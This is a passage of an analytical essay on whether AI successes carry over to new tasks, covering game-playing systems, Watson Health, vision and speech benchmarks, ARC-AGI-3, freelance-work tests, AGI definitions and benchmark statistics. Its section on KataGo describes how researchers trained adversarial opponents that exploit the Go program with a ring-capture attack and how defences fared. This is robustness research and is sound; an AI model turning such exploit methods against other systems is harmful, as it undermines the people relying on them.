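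MuZero went further by learning its own model of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. One turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state and what reward follows, and a third suggests moves and estimates the outcome. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best method in 42 of the 57 Atari games. Its creators hoped the approach would extend to real-world problems for which no simulator exists. Even the version designed to learn from less data needed 200 million frames of experience per game, which suggests why that is hard, since a hospital can't try out treatments on that scale.

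Later uses fit this pattern. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that applied MuZero to controlling the bit rate of compressed video, where a computer can measure every attempt. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, announced in 2022, treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. It found a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 that takes 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best method known before. In 2024 AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model to write mathematical proofs that software could check. Together with a second program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from known protein structures and not from self-play, though it is sometimes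 credited to the same line of work.

The method spread from games to mathematics, a much bigger step than from Go to chess. In both fields, a computer can check answers easily and practise without limit. The spread is therefore good evidence that the method can work on other problems of this kind, but weak evidence that it can work in nursing or diplomacy.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

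A program can be narrow even inside its own domain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The opponent could make only legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

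The first attack got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked that attack, a second one emerged that got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

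The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

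This is a problem for admirers of AlphaGo, and also for Bundy's proposal that AI systems warn users who stray outside the systems' competence. KataGo was playing Go under its usual rules, and its confidence estimate was wrong exactly where a warning would have been useful. But KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, and players had used it for about three years without anyone exploiting the flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The attack undermines the further belief that a program this strong must have grasped the basics that any club player knows.

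KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks and added two more:

- *Practice on ring positions.* A new attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even with 65,536 positions per move.
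- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.
- *A different kind of network.* A program built on a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, lost 78% of games at 65,536 positions.

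The defences made attacks harder, and a defender could usually learn to beat any one fixed opponent. None of them taught the program the general idea of a ring, which human beginners can pick up easily. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem is self-play, because a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes.

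### Watson and Boss

Among the developers of celebrated AI systems, IBM tried hardest to move its system, Watson, into a new field. For each *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson generated many candidate answers, searched a large store of text for evidence for them, and combined hundreds of scores into a level of confidence. IBM saw an obvious use for this in medicine, because doctors have more to read than they can manage.

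The best-known attempt was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. A University of Texas audit found that the project had cost more than $62 million, and the hospital shelved it without using it to treat patients. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a different product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations and training on a small number of invented patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to an investment firm. IBM has since reused the Watson name for watsonx, a platform for language models and other AI that takes little from the quiz machine.

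Bundy had predicted that each new version of Watson would be as narrow as the last, but the version for cancer care failed even at its narrow task. Treatment decisions depend on incomplete records and on evidence that specialists dispute, whereas a quiz clue has one short answer that someone has probably written down. Hospital politics and data systems also contributed to the failure, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to Watson's method. MD Anderson, for example, changed its electronic records system during the project, and Watson could not work with the new one.

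Boss's history is more encouraging, though it was mostly the people, rather than the system, that went on to later projects. The car won the 2007 Urban Challenge by driving about 60 miles in traffic on a closed air base in California, with professional drivers in the other cars and no pedestrians. Bundy writes that it was the first to show that self-driving cars could operate safely alongside humans, which overstates what a course like that could show. Chris Urmson, the team's technical director, joined Google's self-driving project in 2009 and later led it. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the general public around Phoenix in 2020.

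By early 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities, and Baidu was running driverless taxis in Wuhan and elsewhere in China. General Motors, which had backed Boss, stopped funding its own robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. It took thirteen years to get from a prize-winning drive to a public service in one suburban area, and several more to reach a handful of cities. This fits Bar-Hillel's observation that getting a machine to do a task at all is often a smaller step than getting it to do the task well. But engineers did eventually take the larger step, and a sceptic in 2015 who concluded from eight years without a robotaxi that none was coming would have been wrong. Like Boss, robotaxis still cannot do unrelated tasks such as playing chess.

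### Vision and speech at "human parity"

Abramson's examples came from deep learning's success on two benchmarks. In ImageNet's yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. In 2012 a deep network cut the best error rate to about 15%, from about 26% the year before. By 2015 a network from Microsoft had reached 3.6%, below the reported human rate of 5.1%. That rate came from one researcher who had practised on the categories. A second person, with less practice, got 12% of a smaller sample wrong.

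The Switchboard speech benchmark consists of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system got 5.9% of the words wrong, the same as professional transcribers. IBM then measured an error rate of 5.1% for careful transcribers, and Microsoft matched that in 2017. On CallHome, which contains calls between friends and family, both people and machines got about 11% of words wrong. "Human parity" therefore meant parity on one set of recordings, and the human error rate changed when IBM measured it again.

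Three later studies tested how far such results held:

- Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best programs on the old test were nearly always the best on the new one, so the earlier progress was real, but the programs were more fragile than their scores implied.
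- Barbu and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet from photographs of household objects in odd positions, from odd angles and in the wrong rooms. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. A chair lying on its side is still a chair, and people have little trouble with it.
- Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

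Developers have since closed some of these gaps, mainly by training on much broader data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. One version scored 76% on ImageNet without using its labelled training images, the same as a standard network trained on them. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72% and the standard network 33%. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Across a range of unfamiliar recordings, it made roughly half as many errors as a system that had equalled it on a standard test. A lower average error rate doesn't guarantee that the gap between groups of speakers has closed.

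CLIP also blurs the distinction between program and method, because the program itself transfers to new tasks within vision. A user can type the names of new categories and the same network will sort pictures into them, which no winner of the ImageNet contest could do. CLIP still only matches images with text, so it is a narrow system that can't drive a car or play chess.

The successes in vision and Go were not independent, because methods from image recognition spread to Go. AlphaGo processed the board as a 19-by-19 image using convolutional layers, the same kind of component that had succeeded on ImageNet. AlphaGo Zero adopted a later improvement from image recognition.

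### What a few famous cases can tell us

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often AI success carries over to other tasks. Most of them became famous by winning a public contest, and organizers choose contests with clear rules and an undisputed winner. Those features also suit machine learning, because a program can practise many times and get immediate feedback. Watson's failure in medicine drew unusual attention because Watson had already been on television.

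The sample is also biased in Bundy's favour. A team that wants to win at Go has no reason to make its program drive a car, and effort spent on driving would probably make it win fewer games. The winning systems are narrow partly because their makers were each trying to succeed at one task. Bundy replied to Abramson that nobody yet knew how to build a general system. That was true in 2017, but four specialised systems are weak evidence for it.

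Individual cases can refute sweeping claims. AlphaZero showed that a method that masters one hard game need not start from scratch on the next, and KataGo's losses showed that a system can get superhuman results without a sound grasp of the basics. Neither case shows how often competence in one area comes with competence in others. To estimate that, researchers need to choose the tasks before they know the results, give them all to the same system and count the failures as carefully as the successes.

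## How today's systems do on unfamiliar tasks and real work

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are not narrow by Bundy's own test, which is whether one system can do another's job. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of largely unrelated jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he describes how the model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. He knew of no public instructions for turning the keyboard into a console. When he told the model to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects are coming up. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

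An enthusiast chose these jobs, and nobody counted the failures. Still, a model that can do such jobs is not "narrow" in the old sense. A sceptic can still claim that it is really many narrow skills side by side, each of which its developers built with data and training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run his puzzle benchmarks, took roughly this view in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argued that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right. People's reasoning, it argued, is not limited in this way by what they know about a field. To test the claim, we need tasks that nobody has prepared the model for.

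### How preparation gets into the score

If a test's answers were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination. Keeping the questions secret used to be a good defence, but a developer can train a model on huge numbers of similar questions. The model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model is then trained on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the secret ones closely resemble its training data, even though they were never in it.

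The foundation believes that this happened to its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The benchmark uses that colour code, but the prompt did not mention it. Gemini had almost certainly trained on this kind of puzzle, though it is unclear from this example how much that raised its score.

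The harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions, can also contain human preparation. On one of the foundation's games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that outside researchers had built. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness. The model could evidently read the screen and send its moves, but it needed a strategy from people, and that strategy worked on only some games.

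Safety measures can make a score understate a model's ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when its refusals counted as failures. The higher figure is the better guide to the model's ability, since the lower one also reflects what Anthropic lets it answer.

### The ARC puzzles and games

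Each task in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, dates the rapid progress to 2024. That year, programs that continued training during the test reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made large gains where earlier language models had failed. By 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

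ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks and spent about five minutes on each one. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, acts with a few keys or a click, and gets no instructions, not even a statement of the goal. The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made each game different from existing games and from the others in the set.

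The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²,

with a cap to stop one lucky shortcut from dominating. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

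At the launch, Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best score for OpenAI's new model was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% on the same set of private games with a harness that used OpenAI's own features.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
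| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected a popular comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which mixed the two harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

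The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, since every company's model plays under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the 99.9% to compare Astra with people. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and the standard harness removes much of the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning also helps with any long task, unlike a strategy that people have written for a particular kind of game. ARC Prize reports both figures but thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

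People's 100% on this benchmark means that somebody solved each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished every level. The human figure for efficiency comes only from players who finished the level. Astra, at maximum effort with OpenAI's features, used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the benchmark's creators had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, but Astra's results contradicted this within six months. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester received less than $20 per game.

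This result should persuade a sceptic more than a win at Go, because the model had to work out the rules and the goal without being told them. The evidence would be stronger if the type of game had been secret, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data and outsiders cannot tell whether Astra was trained on similar games. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most work. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

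### Hard mathematics and faulty tests

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a score of 98%. The two scores come from different versions of the problems, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026. The corrections make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they can't account for most of it.

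Tier 4 problems aren't routine exercises, but results on them, like DeepMind's successes in mathematics, provide little evidence about how AI systems do on tasks without a definite answer.

Coding tests have had worse problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair jobs from real software projects, and for a time companies competed on it with each new model. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Prior exposure to problems had raised scores while faulty tests had lowered them, so nobody could say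 whether a given score was too high or too low.

### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The freelancers took 29 hours per job on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and count the job as done only if a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

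When the index came out in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5% of the jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Part of that gain came from a better setup, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticize its drafts. Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Opus 5.5 was next with 21.3%, then GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

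Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, but two months later it failed about four in five of these jobs. Being able to discover the rules of a small game evidently doesn't ensure that a system can produce work a client would pay for. But Fable 5.2 completed twice as many jobs as Astra, so Astra's failures don't prove that real work is out of reach. The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which can't continue for long because the maximum is 100%.

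The jobs exclude physical work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so the 41% figure does not apply to all remote work. The systems do best at sound effects, logos, reports, and finding and organizing data. They do worst when many files have to be consistent with one another, as in a model of a house that must be right from every side. They also often fail at programming jobs, which is hard to attribute to a lack of training because coding is one of the fields in which companies have invested most.

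In a similar experiment at Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave models tasks that the organization's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

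The two results are compatible because the first gives credit for partly finished jobs and the second does not. Partial credit can make a model seem closer to replacing a worker than it is, since somebody still has to find and fill in the missing third. Scoring only complete successes understates what a model can do, because a nearly finished report counts for nothing. The difference matters when companies publish results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. That lead is in partial credit, so it doesn't show how many assignments the model can finish.

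In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers the agents produced. A check on one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and stronger models have since come out, but writing the code was not what held the agents back.

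Other assessments of the newest models also show uneven abilities. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The blogger thezvi complains that the model solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one writer's impression, but the problem resembles the common-sense obstacle that Bundy named in 2017.

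Physical tasks were the standard example of what AI could not do, but language models have begun to make progress on them too. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says the model beat most robot-specific systems on RoboDojo and also controlled real robots on tasks it had no explicit training for.

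If independent tests confirm this, it will be one of the clearest cases so far of competence in one domain carrying over to a very different one. For now, the evidence is the company's own statement and results from a simulator. Robots already at work do more limited jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is useful in a factory, but it still means one failure in 25 at a single repetitive task.

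### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think the argument about when AGI will come is out of date. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) argued that LLMs already have general intelligence. They start from the usual definition of AGI and say we should judge machines as we judge people. We decide that a colleague is intelligent from what they say and do over time, without inspecting their brain.

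According to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, the authors sort this evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. They think LLMs have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third. They also argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a body or a humanlike way of thinking.

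This is a good answer to critics who demand more of machines than of people, but it is less convincing about physical abilities. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story observes that the article defines AGI by what humans can do and then dismisses some of those abilities, such as controlling movement, as anthropocentric requirements. The results on paid work raise another difficulty. An expert who wins olympiad medals can usually learn to finish an ordinary assignment to a client's satisfaction, so we seldom need to test a person for both abilities, but we do need to test an LLM for both.

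In the same comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He says that a big enough look-up table, listing a suitable reply to every possible input, could in principle handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from another person's behaviour, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced it. We know that a large team of engineers built the LLM, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence.

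Maudlin is right that behaviour cannot define intelligence, and his point about background knowledge is close to Chollet's about chess. But the look-up table becomes a worse comparison as tasks become less familiar, because somebody would have had to write the right entries in advance. Maudlin replies that the table only has to be possible. That is enough for his conceptual point, but it doesn't make it likely that Astra won its games using anything like a look-up table.

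Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied to the four authors in *Nature* with a stronger demand. He argues that to establish AGI, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism of LLMs cannot fully explain. We know that LLMs work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and in his view this is enough to explain what they do, whereas we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence.

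It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. By the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would show that people are not intelligent either. Knowing a model's training objective also does not tell us how the model solves a problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says nobody has a detailed account of how LLMs acquired their abilities.

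*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Neither could store new long-term memories. These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but the method can be used to identify which abilities a system lacks. However, adding the marks together can hide a serious gap. A system with perfect marks everywhere else and no long-term memory would score 90%, even though it couldn't retain what it learned at work.

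| | What counts as AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Doing almost all cognitive tasks a human can | Already here (February 2026) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities | GPT-5 is 57% of the way (2025) |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not claimed for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Mollick in One Useful Thing | Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | "Almost", for Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

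Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Mollick's leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so he could accept all the failures that involved either in the tests of paid work and still say "almost". For judging whether Bundy was right to think general intelligence distant, the trend in test scores matters more than these verdicts. On nearly every test here, the best scores have risen steeply within a year or two.

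### Bundy's "Big Switch" again

An LLM that calls on a search engine, a calculator and an image generator looks rather like the Big Switch. Bundy objected to the switch because people combine several mental processes on a single task.

The better agents of 2026 combine separate programs. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to check those predictions against what happened. Unlike a switch, which can only choose among programs that someone has already built, Astra built these programs for the game and used them together.

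One job in the Remote Labor Index called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on the model and did not match it. Bundy would have expected this sort of failure from a switch. His objection no longer works as a claim about how such systems must behave, but it still describes one way they go wrong.

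Bundy also expected people to supervise the narrow systems. The critic that reviews drafts for the Remote Labor Index now does a little of that supervision. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI, after adjusting it to match their judgments of earlier models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at it to catch the fake bathroom, and AI systems are still poor at operating 3D software.

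## What statistics across many benchmarks show

People who expect AGI soon can point to patterns across many benchmarks, not just to one spectacular result such as AlphaGo's. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so success at one task is a reason to expect success at others. The best models' abilities also seem to grow at a steady rate. If they do, we can try to work out when AI will reach a given level.

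### Whether abilities rise together

Bundy thought a machine could score high on one dimension of intelligence and zero on the rest. Psychologists faced a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to explain this. Researchers now look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

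A small example shows how this works. Suppose researchers give three tests to many models, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.8, where 1 means that the scores line up perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The researchers rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The total variance is then 3. Next they look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, choosing weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Here the best weights are equal, and the variance of the sum is

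(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) ÷ 3 = 2.6.

Mathematicians call this the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Since 2.6 is 87% of 3, a single number for each model captures 87% of the variation. If the three tests were unrelated, it would capture only a third.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the largest of three studies of this kind. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They used 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history, law and medicine. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

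| | Models | Tests | Variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, for comparison | | | 40–50% |

The second row comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and the third from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests. His 90% also comes from a more generous method, which counts all the variation along the first principal component, while the other two studies count only variation that the tests share. By Krakauer's method, 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would give about 75%, not 66%.

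Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck affects its score less and correlations come out higher. On Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. They also think the lack of any test of spatial ability may have inflated the general factor somewhat. Even so, Bundy's picture of separate dimensions fits the LLM results badly, since a model that does well on a history test will probably do well on a law test too.

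Krakauer argues that the general factor has been getting weaker. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among the models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

That last group has only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores in the larger groups to see what chance could produce. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores was 64% or more one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a result more often with four models, so the 64% hardly shows that the latest group has a general factor, let alone that the factor has weakened. His comparison of two earlier groups is better evidence, though each had only seven models. On five tests, the first component's share fell from 92% for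 models released up to March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months, and both figures are well above chance.

He also claims that abilities now trade off against each other. When he subtracted the general factor from the scores, the remainders were negatively correlated, by −0.24 on average. But the subtraction itself produces this result. If five tests have equal weight in the general factor, as they nearly did here, each model's remainders must add up to zero, so a surplus on one test means a deficit elsewhere. The average correlation is then about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

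### What could produce a general factor

Later models are better at almost everything, and this alone would make scores rise together. To test how much this explains, Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 90% before this adjustment. Progress over time explains some of the pattern, but models of the same age also tend to be consistently good or bad across benchmarks.

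Scores on different benchmarks might be correlated because the abilities they test share a mechanism. Nearly all LLMs have a similar design and learn by predicting text, so a model that predicts text better could be better at reasoning in general. The cause might instead be training data, since a company that collects more and better text will improve its model's history, law and arithmetic at once. Companies also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, and a rich company can prepare for all of them. Krakauer mentions another possible explanation, which Godfrey Thomson proposed for human test scores in 1916. If each test draws on many small skills, and different tests draw on some of the same ones, the scores will be correlated even without a single general ability.

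Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and practised skill. This resembles Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring new ones efficiently. The difference matters for Abramson's side of the dispute because a shared ability to reason should help with a task nobody has prepared the model for, while broad preparation might not. Correlations can't settle the question, and a more direct test would be to train a model further in one subject and see whether its scores in unrelated subjects rise.

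Even a perfect correlation between models does not show that any one of them has broad abilities. Suppose three models took a law exam and a practical test of house repair:

| | Law exam | House repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 4% |
| Model B | 75% | 7% |
| Model C | 90% | 10% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and the general factor accounts for all the variation, yet the best model fails nine in ten repairs. If all three models had scored zero on repairs, the researchers would have dropped the test because its scores did not vary. The method therefore cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares.

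Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses with three tests that psychologists use on people. One is Raven's matrices, in which the test taker works out the missing pattern in a grid. Models' scores on the picture version barely correlated (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks, although at most ten models took it, so the true correlation could be much higher. In another test, the models searched boxes for a hidden token and had to remember, or read from a record, where they had already looked. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version that used only images and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People had no such trouble with pictures. These models are now old, but the study shows that a strong general factor on text benchmarks can hide a large gap elsewhere.

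### How METR and Epoch measure the trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

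METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success (its 50% horizon), and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The curve averages over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. Of the tasks near that length, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

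The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how the horizon has grown. It was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

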